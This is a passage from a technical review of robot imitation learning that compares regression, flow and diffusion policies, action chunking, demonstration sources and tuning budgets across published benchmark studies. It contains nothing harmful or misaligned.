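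The smaller state reduces the policy's processing capacity as well as its memory. The default BC-RNN has no feed-forward layers apart from its output, so the recurrent part does nearly all the computation. On Transport, cutting the state size from 400 to 100 shrinks the recurrent part from about 2 million weights to about 140,000. The policy also resets its recurrent state every 10 steps, or half a second, so the larger state can't help by storing information from the whole task.

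Mandlekar and colleagues think the added layers hurt performance through overfitting. During tuning, plain BC did better with larger feed-forward layers, but BC-RNN did best with none. They explain this by saying that the recurrent part already had enough capacity. The 12.6-point drop on Transport is less certain than the drop from the smaller state, because results for both the default and the enlarged network varied by almost 7 points across three seeds. But the added layers lowered the average on all four datasets, including a larger drop of 19 points on Transport with mixed operators.

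In image-based policies, the network that processes the images also needs more capacity. Replacing the default 18-layer network, ResNet-18, with a much shallower one cut success from 82.0% to 50.0% on Square and from 72.0% to 54.0% on Transport. This reduced success more than replacing BC-RNN with plain BC did on Square, and by about the same amount on Transport.

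## Diffusion and flow policies against plain regression

Many recent robot policies learn by behavioural cloning and generate their actions with a diffusion or flow model, the kinds of model used in image generators. These policies usually score higher than older ones. But they also use different networks and predict more actions at a time, so only a controlled comparison can show how much the generative part contributes.

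### Two ways to produce an action

A regression policy is a network π that outputs one action for each observation s. Training minimises

regression loss = average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over all pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations.

The best prediction under this loss is the average of the expert's actions for a given observation. Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (a = −1) and half steer right (a = +1). The average is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Researchers call data multimodal when the same observation comes with several distinct actions.

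A flow policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in small steps. During training, the program draws noise z from a normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the expert's action: x = ta + (1 − t)z. The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the expert's action at t = 1. A network v learns the velocity that leads from one to the other:

flow loss = average of ‖v(x, t, s) − (a − z)‖².

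To act, the policy draws a new z and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1, for example in nine steps. In the obstacle example, a perfectly trained flow policy ends at +1 if it starts at z = 0.5 and at −1 if it starts at z = −0.5. With a single step it would output 0, like regression, because at t = 0 the mixture contains no information about the action and the best velocity points to the average action. Diffusion policies work similarly, but their network learns to predict the noise in a noisy action, and the policy removes that noise over many steps.

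### What the 46.9% compares

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for generative policies. It reports an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. This is a relative gain, so tasks where the earlier methods did badly count most. With object poses as input, going from 0.31 to 0.87 on Tool Hang is a gain of 181%, while going from 0.91 to 1.00 on Can is a gain of 10%.

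None of the three baselines was plain regression. One was BC-RNN, the recurrent method from robomimic, which outputs a mixture of bell curves. The others were IBC, which scores candidate actions and picks the best, and BET, a transformer that chooses a cluster of similar actions and then refines the choice. The comparison with BC-RNN changed four things at once:

| | BC-RNN | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|
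| Network | Recurrent | U-Net (convolutions over time) or transformer |
| Output | Mixture of bell curves | Denoised sample |
| Prediction | One action at a time | A chunk of actions |
| Commands to the robot | Velocities | Target positions |

Chi and colleagues gave each method the type of command that worked best for it, because BC-RNN and BET did worse with target positions. This compares the complete methods fairly, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from diffusion.

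The paper's own results suggest that the choice of network matters a great deal. On Tool Hang with object poses, Diffusion Policy scored 0.87 with the transformer but only 0.30 with the U-Net, about the same as BC-RNN's 0.31. With images, the U-Net did better (0.73 against 0.47). On a task where the robot has to push two blocks into two squares in any order, Diffusion Policy placed both blocks in 94% of rollouts with the transformer and 11% with the U-Net, compared with 71% for BET. If the paper had tested only the U-Net, diffusion would have roughly matched BC-RNN on Tool Hang with object poses and done much worse than BET on block pushing.

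### The same networks trained both ways

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, ran the missing comparison on 28 simulated benchmarks, with inputs ranging from object poses and images to 3D point clouds and written instructions. For the backbone, the main network that computes the action, they used the U-Net and transformer from Diffusion Policy and a newer diffusion transformer (DiT) on most single-task benchmarks. Each had about 20 million weights and was trained with three seeds. To turn a flow policy into a regression policy, they set its noise and time inputs to zero and trained it to output the action directly, keeping everything else the same.

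Regression matched flow on most tasks. Flow led by more than 5% on only a handful, mainly those that need high precision. On Tool Hang with object poses, flow averaged 0.78 across the backbones and regression averaged 0.58. Regression sometimes won, as on Transport with images and demonstrations from experienced operators, where its best result was 0.94 and flow's was 0.84.

This overall result uses the best backbone for each method and the best checkpoint of each run, which raises scores. The methods differ more often when compared on a single backbone. On Square with object poses and mixed operators, flow beat regression 0.75 to 0.53 with the DiT, averaged over the last five checkpoints, but lost 0.78 to 0.82 with the U-Net. Regression is therefore competitive if the researcher has time to try several backbones, but riskier with only one.

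### Backbones and error measures

Pan and colleagues also replaced squared error with absolute error, which makes the best prediction the median of the expert's actions instead of the mean. The table gives success rates on Tool Hang with object poses, averaged over five checkpoints and three seeds.

| Backbone | Regression, squared error | Regression, absolute error | Flow, squared error | Flow, absolute error |
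|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DiT | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

On Tool Hang, changing the backbone shifts squared-error regression's results by up to 34 points, and changing the error measure shifts the DiT's by 28. Flow beats regression by 14 to 38 points in every matched pair, and the best flow policy beats the best regression policy by 19. The two effects are about equally large, so these numbers don't support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that architecture matters far more than the choice between generative and regression policies. Their conclusion does fit the many tasks where the two methods tie.

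An older backbone can outperform a newer one. A plain feed-forward network with modern refinements was regression's best backbone on Tool Hang, and on Transport, flow with this network could beat flow with the transformer. Regression did best relative to flow at the smallest network sizes and gained less from larger networks, so a comparison at a single size can favour either method.

The error measure had the opposite effect on LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 tasks with written instructions. Here the researchers fine-tuned π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. The table shows success rates in per cent on two of LIBERO's task sets: LIBERO-10, which contains long tasks, and a set that tests different goals.

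| | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, squared error | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Regression, absolute error | 62.4 | 88.0 |
| Flow | 81.6 | 95.0 |

On LIBERO-10, regression trails flow by 3.6 points when trained with squared error. Switching to absolute error lowers regression's score by another 15.6 points, more than four times the original gap. Earlier work had recommended absolute error for regression, so a researcher following that advice would have reported a 19.2-point advantage for flow. On Tool Hang, however, absolute error improved regression with two of the three backbones. Neither error measure is a safe default, so a fair comparison needs to test regression with both.

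### Why executing several actions at once helps

Predicting and executing actions in chunks also came into wide use along with generative policies. Pan and colleagues found that regression with long chunks could beat flow with short ones on precise tasks. Chunk length also mattered for a policy with no trained network to produce the action, which instead blends the actions taken in the most similar recorded situations. On Tool Hang, this policy succeeded in 0% of rollouts with single actions, 4% with chunks of 8, 12% with chunks of 16 and 2% with chunks of 32.

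Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain part of this effect in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. With continuous actions, a cloned policy never matches the expert exactly. Its small errors can grow exponentially over an episode, even when the robot is stable by itself, because the policy reacts wrongly to its own deviations and makes them worse. With chunking, the policy reacts less often, so the robot's natural stability has time to shrink the deviations.

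Suppose that a robot's deviation from the expert's path would shrink on its own to 0.8 of its size at each step, but the policy has learned a bad correction that adds 0.3 times the deviation it observes. If the policy observes the robot at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 each time, without limit.

Now let the policy plan ℓ actions from one observation. It wrongly expects its corrections to work, with the deviation shrinking to 0.8 of its size at each step, so it plans corrections of 0.3, 0.24, 0.192 and so on times the deviation it saw. By the end of the chunk, the true deviation has changed by a factor of

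0.8^(ℓ−1) × (0.8 + 0.3ℓ).

| Actions per observation, ℓ | Change per chunk | Change after 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | × 2,048 |
| 2 | × 1.12 | × 93 |
| 4 | × 1.02 | × 1.6 |
| 8 | × 0.67 | × 0.02 |
| 16 | × 0.20 | × 0.0003 |

The policy is equally wrong in every row, but from five actions per observation its errors die out instead of growing.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the robot is stable without feedback and that the policy's plan would be stable if the robot behaved as the plan implies. If the chunks are long enough, the total error over an episode is at most a constant times the policy's error on the expert's data, however long the episode is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as how strongly the policy reacts to deviations, so short chunks are often enough.

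To benefit from chunking, the policy has to execute the chunk, not just predict it. In a test on Tool Hang, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised success, while predicting further ahead had only a small effect. The expert was a deterministic policy and the learner saw the full state, so neither multimodal data nor hidden information can explain the gain.

The theorem requires stability, though. When a policy sends target positions to a robot arm, a low-level controller provides that stability by pulling the arm towards them. The running HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking was disastrous there. Long chunks also slow the robot's reactions to surprises, and Chi and colleagues found that executing 8 actions at a time was best on most of their tasks. Diffusion Policy used both target positions and chunks, a combination that this theory supports, while BC-RNN used neither.

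### A two-step policy that matches flow

These settings don't explain why flow still wins on precise tasks when the backbone and chunk length are the same. To find out, Pan and colleagues built a policy halfway between regression and flow, which they call the minimal iterative policy. It uses one network π twice:

1. The network makes a first guess, a₀ = π(s, 0, 0), from the observation alone.
2. It receives 0.9 times that guess and outputs the final action, π(s, 0.9a₀, 0.9).

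The last input tells the network which step it is on. Training uses squared error for both steps:

loss = average of ‖π(s, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(s, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖².

In the second term, the network receives a slightly noisy copy of the expert's action and is trained to recover the original. Without the noise z, it could fit this term by dividing its input by 0.9, and might never learn to correct a bad first guess. The policy uses no randomness when it acts and doesn't learn a distribution over actions, so it can't represent two different ways around an obstacle.

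It nevertheless matched flow closely in most tests. On LIBERO-10 it scored 82.2%, and on Tool Hang it scored 0.71 with the U-Net, 0.72 with the transformer and 0.85 with the DiT, using squared error. It needs two passes through the network per prediction, compared with nine for flow. Removing one ingredient at a time on Tool Hang gave these average success rates across the backbones:

| Version | Success rate |
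|---|---|
| Two steps with noise | 0.80 |
| Two steps without noise | 0.54 |
| One step with noise | 0.54 |
| Two steps with noise, but no training target for the first | 0.42 |

On this task, then, the benefit comes from refining a guess, with training at each step and some noise, and not from learning the full distribution of actions. But the two-step policy doesn't always match flow. On Square with images and experienced operators, the two-step policy with the transformer averaged 0.04 over the last five checkpoints, against 0.93 for flow. Its best checkpoint reached 0.90, so training must have gone wrong at some point, and the paper doesn't explain why.

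It is also unclear why refinement helps. All the methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, but those errors are a poor guide to success. When Pan and colleagues nudged the robot off the expert's path, flow and the two-step policy gave actions closer to combinations of what experts had done in similar situations. The researchers think this matters most in precise tasks, but they cannot explain why refinement produces it.

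*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) looks for the cause in the distribution of prediction errors. It fine-tunes a pretrained GR00T model with squared error and with flow on three benchmarks, and finds that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict. Under squared error, an error ten times as large produces a gradient ten times as large, so a few unusual examples can dominate training. According to the paper, flow training balances these gradients better because the network receives a noisy version of the correct action as input. This could explain why absolute error, whose gradient doesn't grow with the error, often helped regression on Tool Hang. It doesn't explain why absolute error did so badly on LIBERO-10.

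### When a generative policy is still worth having

The usual argument for generative policies is that human demonstrations are multimodal. Pan and colleagues looked for multimodal behavior in situations where several actions should be equally good. One was Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on either side. All of their flow policy's samples went to the same side, but Chi and colleagues had reported that Diffusion Policy went left and right equally often on this task. The two teams used different generative models, and the disagreement is unresolved.

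Pan and colleagues then replaced each action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging should fail badly if the samples represent different strategies, but success fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool Hang and from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T.

They also collected new Tool Hang demonstrations from a deterministic policy, so that the data contained no conflicting actions. Flow still scored higher, 0.72 to 0.64, so multimodality can't explain the whole gap. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which suggests that variety or noise in the human data may account for a good part of it, although some of the narrowing comes from flow's own lower score. In a further test, the policy that generated the data paused from time to time, as people do, but this didn't increase flow's lead with any of the three backbones.

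Multimodality is probably missing because demonstrations are sparse. Two recordings rarely contain exactly the same observation with different actions, so a regression network can learn to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one. In a simulated kitchen where people had done the subtasks in different orders, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did.

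*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) supports this explanation. Its method queries the demonstrator repeatedly in the same state to collect several actions, which is possible when the demonstrator is a program. In one state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the resulting diffusion policy covered three, while ten samples from a policy trained on ordinary recordings all approached the same grasp. A regression policy trained on these more varied data would risk averaging incompatible grasps, so the near-tie on standard benchmarks may not hold for such data.

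*MARS Policy* (2026) likewise adds tasks designed to require several directions, grasping poses or speeds, because standard benchmarks may not test whether a policy can represent multiple actions. Its method is meant to do so only where they matter. The paper reports a 16.67% improvement in average success over a flow baseline on real robots, with 83.20% less delay in computing actions.

The controlled comparison has other limits. Pan and colleagues tested flow models but not diffusion or autoregressive ones, and they leave open whether their findings hold for large-scale pretraining, where one model learns many tasks from many sources. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) applies a similar approach to autonomous driving. It compares three policies: a diffusion policy with an added regression loss, a diffusion policy without it, and plain squared-error cloning. It limits its claims to the effect of the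 added loss.

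## Changing the demonstrations or the base learner reverses rankings

Most of the comparisons so far kept the demonstrations fixed. Changing the demonstrations, or the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, can turn one of the best methods in a benchmark into one of the worst. For example, Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison exists in two versions with opposite recommendations.

### One paper, two recommendations

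In the first version, from August 2021, Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommended considering non-adversarial methods. Their best method was GMMIL (generative moment matching imitation learning), which replaces the trained discriminator with a fixed similarity formula:

learned reward = average similarity to the expert's observation–action pairs − average similarity to the agent's own pairs.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank also warned that GAIL can be difficult to apply in practice, partly because adversarial training is unstable.

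Arulkumaran and Lillrank published the second version, from September 2023, in the proceedings of the Asian Conference on Machine Learning. In this version, GAIL does well with every number of demonstrations they tried. With five demonstrations on HalfCheetah, GAIL had a return of 11,239, compared with 300 for GMMIL. Both versions have the same title, so a citation that gives only the title doesn't show which version's advice is meant.

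Each version gave every method the same number of tuning trials, so neither simply tuned its winner harder. But a great deal changed between them:

| | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Base learner | PPO | SAC |
| Physics simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| Demonstration dataset | "medium" | "expert" |
| Steps kept from each demonstration | every 20th | all |
| Absorbing states | no | yes |
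| Tuning trials per method | 20 | 30 |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 |

In such datasets, "medium" usually means that a partly trained agent made the recordings. The two simulators' versions of HalfCheetah also use different rewards, so returns from the two versions of the paper aren't comparable, and only the ranking within each version is meaningful.

No experiment changed one row of the table and kept the others, so the change in rankings can't be attributed to any single row. Older results narrow the possible explanations for GAIL. Ho and Ermon's original GAIL used an on-policy learner, thinned demonstrations and no absorbing states, and still matched the expert on HalfCheetah, so those three choices alone don't explain why GAIL ranked below other methods in the 2021 version. The cause could be the simulator, the weaker demonstrations, PPO in particular, GAIL's other settings or some combination.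 Absorbing states can't directly explain GAIL's later success on HalfCheetah either, since MuJoCo's version of that task never ends early.

Rerunning the 2023 program with PPO would be a good first test. If GMMIL then beat GAIL on the same robots and demonstrations, changing the base learner would be enough to reverse the ranking.

### Three methods that failed off-policy

In 2023, Arulkumaran and Lillrank adapted GMMIL, RED (random expert distillation) and DRIL (disagreement-regularised imitation learning) from on-policy learners to SAC, and couldn't get good results from any of them. RED trains a network on the expert's data to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. The copy is accurate only near that data, so the agent earns more reward where the copying error is small. DRIL trains several policies by behavioural cloning and rewards the agent for actions in situations where those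 policies agree.

The comparison also included two methods designed for off-policy learning. PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning) matches the agent's steps to nearby expert steps and rewards closer matches more. AdRIL (adversarial reward-moment imitation learning) gives expert transitions a positive reward, the current policy's transitions zero reward, and older policies' transitions a negative reward. The table shows returns for 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations.

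| | HalfCheetah, 5 | HalfCheetah, 10 | HalfCheetah, 25 | Walker2d, 5 | Walker2d, 10 | Walker2d, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 11,239 | 11,571 | 11,392 | 5,110 | 5,042 | 5,056 |
| PWIL | 10,776 | 10,591 | 10,786 | 3,679 | 4,185 | 3,855 |
| AdRIL | 37 | 5,957 | 11,244 | 169 | 2,267 | 4,963 |
| Behavioural cloning | 52 | 184 | 5,551 | 909 | 4,688 | 4,956 |
| GMMIL | 300 | 448 | 620 | 60 | 236 | 13 |
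| RED | −112 | 979 | −63 | 1,052 | 217 | 246 |
| DRIL | −63 | −118 | −60 | −21 | −12 | −30 |

Arulkumaran and Lillrank had earlier tuned the on-policy versions of GMMIL, RED and DRIL successfully. They put considerable effort into tuning the off-policy versions and tried extra regularisation, but the returns stayed low. They suspect a fundamental problem with the move to off-policy training. The learned rewards did rise during training, as they should when an agent gets better at imitating. The critic may have led the policy to behaviour that these reward formulas wrongly rate highly, but the evidence doesn't settle this.

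The adaptation also changed more than the base learner. GMMIL compares each of the agent's transitions with each of the expert's. With 25 demonstrations of 1,000 steps and a batch of 256 agent transitions, that would take 6.4 million comparisons per update. The 2023 program therefore compares the agent's transitions with a random batch of the expert's, limited in size, which makes the reward noisier. GMMIL's poor results could come from this shortcut as well as from SAC.

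Using the same base learner for every method removes one difference between them, but the choice of learner still favours some methods over others. AdRIL's theory requires a learner like SAC, and GAIL had benefited from years of work on off-policy versions, while GMMIL, RED and DRIL came from on-policy research. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* treats the on-policy learner as GAIL's main weakness, yet GMMIL, RED and DRIL worked only with an on-policy learner. A comparison that used PPO throughout might favour them just as unfairly. Testing each method on the learner it was designed for, as well as the common one, would show how much the choice matters.

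### How many demonstrations

The ranking in the same table also depends on the number of demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, PWIL is far ahead of AdRIL with five demonstrations but slightly behind with 25. On Walker2d, PWIL has four times the return of behavioural cloning with five demonstrations, but behavioural cloning is ahead with ten. Testing only one number of demonstrations would not have shown these reversals.

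The automatic tuning changed the algorithm as the amount of data increased, so the extra data alone doesn't explain AdRIL's improvement. One of AdRIL's settings controls how often it starts treating the agent's recent transitions as old ones. For five demonstrations, the search set this to 0, which turns AdRIL into the earlier method SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), so the results labelled "AdRIL" there are SQIL results. For 10 and 25 demonstrations, the search chose intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 updates, respectively. SQIL gives expert transitions a reward of 1 and all the agent's transitions a reward of 0. As the agent improves, its good transitions still get a reward of 0, so performance can collapse.

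Arulkumaran and Lillrank chose one configuration for all four robots, based on the robot with the lowest return. They acknowledge that this gives up some performance on individual robots. With five demonstrations, AdRIL had the highest return on Hopper (3,584, slightly above GAIL's 3,518) under the same settings that failed on HalfCheetah. Choosing settings separately for each robot might therefore have changed the rankings.

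### When a person makes the demonstrations

Trained agents made all the demonstrations in these two versions, as in most adversarial imitation research. These demonstrations are unusually easy to copy because the expert, like the learner, is a neural network that chooses each action from the current observation. Human demonstrations are harder to copy because people also act on memory and plans, and they pause to think. During a pause, the recorded action is nearly always "do nothing", and the action that matters is rare.

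Orsini and colleagues could directly compare demonstrations from a trained agent and from people on two tasks, door and hammer. AIRL's reward formula did best with the agent's demonstrations, and −ln(1 − D) did best with human ones. With human demonstrations, the discriminator also worked better with narrower networks, more regularisation and lower learning rates. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions helped on most tasks with agent data, but hurt with human data.

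Their explanation for the reward formulas starts with a difference in length between the human recordings and the agent's episodes. Each recording ended when the person decided the task was finished, but the agent's episodes always last exactly 200 steps. Some recordings are shorter and others longer, so the agent may be unable to match them exactly.

With a perfect discriminator, each formula makes the agent minimise a different measure of the gap between its behaviour and the expert's. AIRL's formula corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

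KL = average, over the agent's behaviour, of ln(agent's share / expert's share),

where a share is the fraction of time spent in a given situation. If the agent ever does something the expert never does, the expert's share is zero and the divergence is infinite. The formula −ln(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the agent and the expert with an even mixture of the two and averages the results. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

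For example, suppose a person opens the door and stops after 150 steps. An agent that copies those steps perfectly still has 50 steps left, a quarter of its episode, after the door is open. The table shows both divergences for different amounts of human data from this part of the task.

| Human's share of time after opening | Kullback–Leibler | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
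| 1% | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.10 |

The agent does the same thing in every row. With AIRL's formula, the unavoidable 50 steps can outweigh everything else, and the agent might learn to open the door slowly to delay them. Their effect stays small with −ln(1 − D). A mismatch in speed could also explain why actions hurt the discriminator, since the agent may have to make the same movement faster or slower than the person did.

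The survival bias described earlier can't explain this reversal, because the agent can't end these episodes early. But two tasks are very little evidence, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge. The human datasets also have quirks that have little to do with human demonstrations in general. Besides the length mismatch, some hammer demonstrations have such low returns that the researchers suspect they failed. If the length mismatch caused the reversal, AIRL's formula might do just as well on human recordings with a fixed length. These results are a good reason to test both formulas on human data, but not to assume that −ln(1 − D) will do better.

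### The same reversal without a discriminator

The source of the data also matters for methods that learn only from recordings. In the robomimic study, Mandlekar and colleagues compared BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning method, with plain behavioural cloning. On the Lift task, with data from a trained agent, BCQ succeeded in 91.3% of rollouts and cloning in 65.3%. On the Square task, with data from an experienced operator, BCQ succeeded in only 50.0% and cloning in 78.7%.

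Lift and Square are different tasks, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the data caused the reversal. The Can task is more informative because it has data from all three sources. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies that use object poses.

| Can | Trained agent | One experienced operator | Six operators of mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 |
| BC-RNN | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
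| BC | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| IRIS | 48.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| HBC | 40.7 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| CQL | 1.3 | 38.0 | 22.0 |

BCQ drops from first to fifth when the demonstrations come from people instead of an agent. HBC, which imitates through subgoals, trails plain behavioral cloning by 24 points on the agent's data but beats it on both human datasets.

However, the datasets differ in size and quality as well as source. To make the agent's data, the researchers saved copies of a reinforcement learning agent at regular points in its training and recorded 300 rollouts from each. The resulting dataset is larger than either human dataset and includes clumsy early attempts as well as expert ones. Plain cloning copies good and bad attempts alike, whereas BCQ also uses a reward for completing the task and can learn to prefer the good ones.

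But uneven quality isn't enough to give BCQ an advantage. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, putting the can in the bin in one and throwing it outside in the other. BCQ succeeded in only 44.7% of rollouts, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning, even though an algorithm that uses rewards should benefit from such clear examples of success and failure. The agent's data may suit BCQ because reinforcement learning agents explore, so their recordings show what happens after many different actions in similar situations, but Mandlekar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

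The operators' skill matters too. In one comparison on Square, each policy learned from 100 demonstrations by two operators. HBC beat BC-RNN with the least skilled pair (44.7% against 39.3%), and BC-RNN beat HBC with the most skilled (66.0% against 61.3%). With three seeds and gaps this small, that reversal could be chance. Combining the two sets had a larger effect. Adding the least skilled pair's demonstrations to the most skilled pair's raised BC-RNN's success rate by 7.3 points and lowered plain cloning's by 12.0, so the advantage of a policy with memory grew from 7 points to 27 without any change to either algorithm.

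*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* varied demonstration quality more systematically. It sorted the demonstrations by their true return, kept the best or worst 60% to 90%, and compared its own method with T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. The paper generally reports better returns for its own method as quality fell, but T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah. On a simulated lunar landing task with human demonstrations, none of the baselines appeared able to learn, so that task alone would give little evidence of how they rank on cleaner data.

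### Keeping every 20th step

Researchers often thin demonstrations before training, as Ho and Ermon did in the original GAIL experiments. Orsini and colleagues followed them, keeping every 20th observation–action pair "to make the tasks harder". On HalfCheetah, this cut 11,000 pairs to 550.

Thinning the demonstrations hurts behavioural cloning more than adversarial imitation. Cloning learns only from the demonstrations, so it loses 95% of its training examples. An adversarial agent uses them only to train the discriminator and still gets as much practice in the environment as before. Thinning also rules out some of the strongest forms of cloning, because recurrent policies such as BC-RNN need consecutive observations and policies that predict action chunks need consecutive actions.

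In the 2023 version of their paper, Arulkumaran and Lillrank object to thinning, which they had used themselves in 2021. Recording whole demonstrations takes the most effort in imitation learning, so a practitioner who has 11 of them has no reason to discard most of each one. Thinning also doesn't reproduce the effect of having few demonstrations. The 550 pairs are only about as many as in half of one HalfCheetah demonstration, but because they come from 11 separate runs, they cover more situations than 550 consecutive steps from one run. A thinned dataset is therefore easier to learn from than a short recording of the same size, and harder than the full set. Results with and without thinning aren't directly comparable, and readers may miss the difference when only an appendix mentions it.

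Thinning can also interfere with absorbing states. If a program thins a demonstration after marking its end, it has only about a 1 in 20 chance of keeping the transition that shows how the episode ended. The program needs to add that transition back or exempt it from thinning.

Full demonstrations don't always make cloning competitive, though. The next table gives cloning's return as a percentage of GAIL's in the 2023 version, which used every step of each demonstration.

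| Demonstrations | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 41% | 2% | 32% | 93% |
| 25 | 85% | 49% | 94% | 98% |

In the 2023 results, cloning with 25 full demonstrations reached only about half of GAIL's return on HalfCheetah. Ho and Ermon's cloned policy had a normalised score of 0.84 on the same task with 25 thinned demonstrations, which contained about a twentieth as many state-action pairs. Their expert was much slower and may have been easier to copy, and the cloning settings also differed, so thinning is only one of several choices that affect how strong cloning looks. Training the same policies on thinned and full versions of the same demonstrations would isolate its effect, but the 2023 results don't include that test.

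The argument for thinning is that standard benchmarks can be too easy without it. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) tested a program that learns nothing. At each step on Hopper, it finds the most similar recorded observation and repeats the expert's action. Its average return was 3,530, and the expert's was 3,536. On MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, replaying a single recorded sequence of actions solved the task from 100 different starts. Copying works because these tasks begin almost the same way every time. Thinning makes copying harder but leaves the starts just as similar, so testing the agent in situations that differ from the demonstrations is a more direct solution.

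### Newer benchmarks that vary the data

Gavenski and Rodrigues built such a test from mazes. An agent sees an image of a 5 × 5 maze and has to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The benchmark has 100 mazes each for training, validation and testing, and no maze appears twice. They compared six methods, including DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action during training, and BCO and IUPE, which learn without seeing the expert's actions. They also gave behavioural cloning ten times as much training, and tried a larger image network, ResNet-18.

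| Success rate | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| BCO | 70% | 2% | 3% |
| GAIL | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| SQIL | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Cloning, longer training | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Cloning, ResNet-18 | 100% | 56% | 53% |

BCO is second on the training mazes and fifth on the validation mazes. On the test mazes, all six methods are within 5 percentage points of each other, so their order means very little. Cloning originally ranked fifth, but changing the image network raised its success rate to ten times that of the best method in the original comparison. This shows that the original comparison mostly measured the effect of a poor choice of network and training time. It isn't evidence that cloning is the best of the six, because the other methods might improve just as much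 with the same change.

Several recent papers on robot manipulation keep the learner fixed and change how they produce the demonstrations. *OneDemo* (2026) generates a full dataset from one recorded demonstration. BC-RNN policies trained on its data succeeded in 99.6% of rollouts on average across nine two-arm tasks. DexMimicGen, an earlier generator, had reported 76.3% with datasets of the same size. The 23-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between algorithms in the robomimic study.

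The two datasets cover a similar range of starting arrangements, but *OneDemo*'s movements vary less around the objects. More consistent movements are probably easier to clone, which would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that regression came closer to flow when a deterministic policy generated the demonstrations. However, the 76.3% is DexMimicGen's published figure. *OneDemo* uses absolute target positions as actions, and if the older result used a different kind of action, that could explain some of the gap.

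Demonstrations can be too consistent. *DiscoDemo* (2026) compares policies trained on human demonstrations, altered copies of human demonstrations, and demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents. The small set of human demonstrations covered too few situations, and policies trained on it had low success rates. The altered copies covered more situations, but the resulting policies were often slow, probably because they copied people's detours. An agent trained without an incentive for variety often found one direct solution, and policies trained on its data were the fastest when they succeeded. When the agent also had an incentive to find several different solutions, the resulting policies had the highest success rates and were almost as fast. The best source of demonstrations therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark measures success or speed.

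An experiment can compare datasets fairly without comparing learners fairly. *DynaMimicGen* (2025) tests two data generators with two learners. It trains the recurrent cloning policy on 1,000 generated demonstrations but Diffusion Policy on 200, following the convention of the original Diffusion Policy work. Each learner gets the same number of demonstrations from both generators, so the comparison between generators is sound. But the same results don't allow a fair comparison between the learners, because the recurrent policy had five times as much data.

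## How much tuning each method gets

Even when every method gets the same inputs, networks and demonstrations, a comparison is unfair if researchers tune their own method for weeks and run the others once. The tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter configurations researchers may try for a method before reporting its result. Researchers can compare methods at their published default settings, after a stated amount of tuning, or at their best possible settings.

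### Three questions, three winners

In an invented example, method A scores 0.7 whatever its settings. Method B scores 0.9 in one configuration out of ten and 0.4 in the rest. Method C scores 0.95 in one configuration out of a hundred and 0.3 in the rest. The published defaults of B and C are low-scoring configurations.

Someone who tries k random configurations of B misses the good ones every time with probability 0.9ᵏ. The expected score of the best configuration found is therefore

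0.4 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) = 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ.

More generally, let s₁ < s₂ < … be a method's possible scores, and let F(s) be the share of its configurations that score s or less. Then

expected best of k = sum over i of sᵢ × (F(sᵢ)ᵏ − F(sᵢ₋₁)ᵏ), with F(s₀) = 0.

| Random configurations tried | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
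| 9 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Optimum | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

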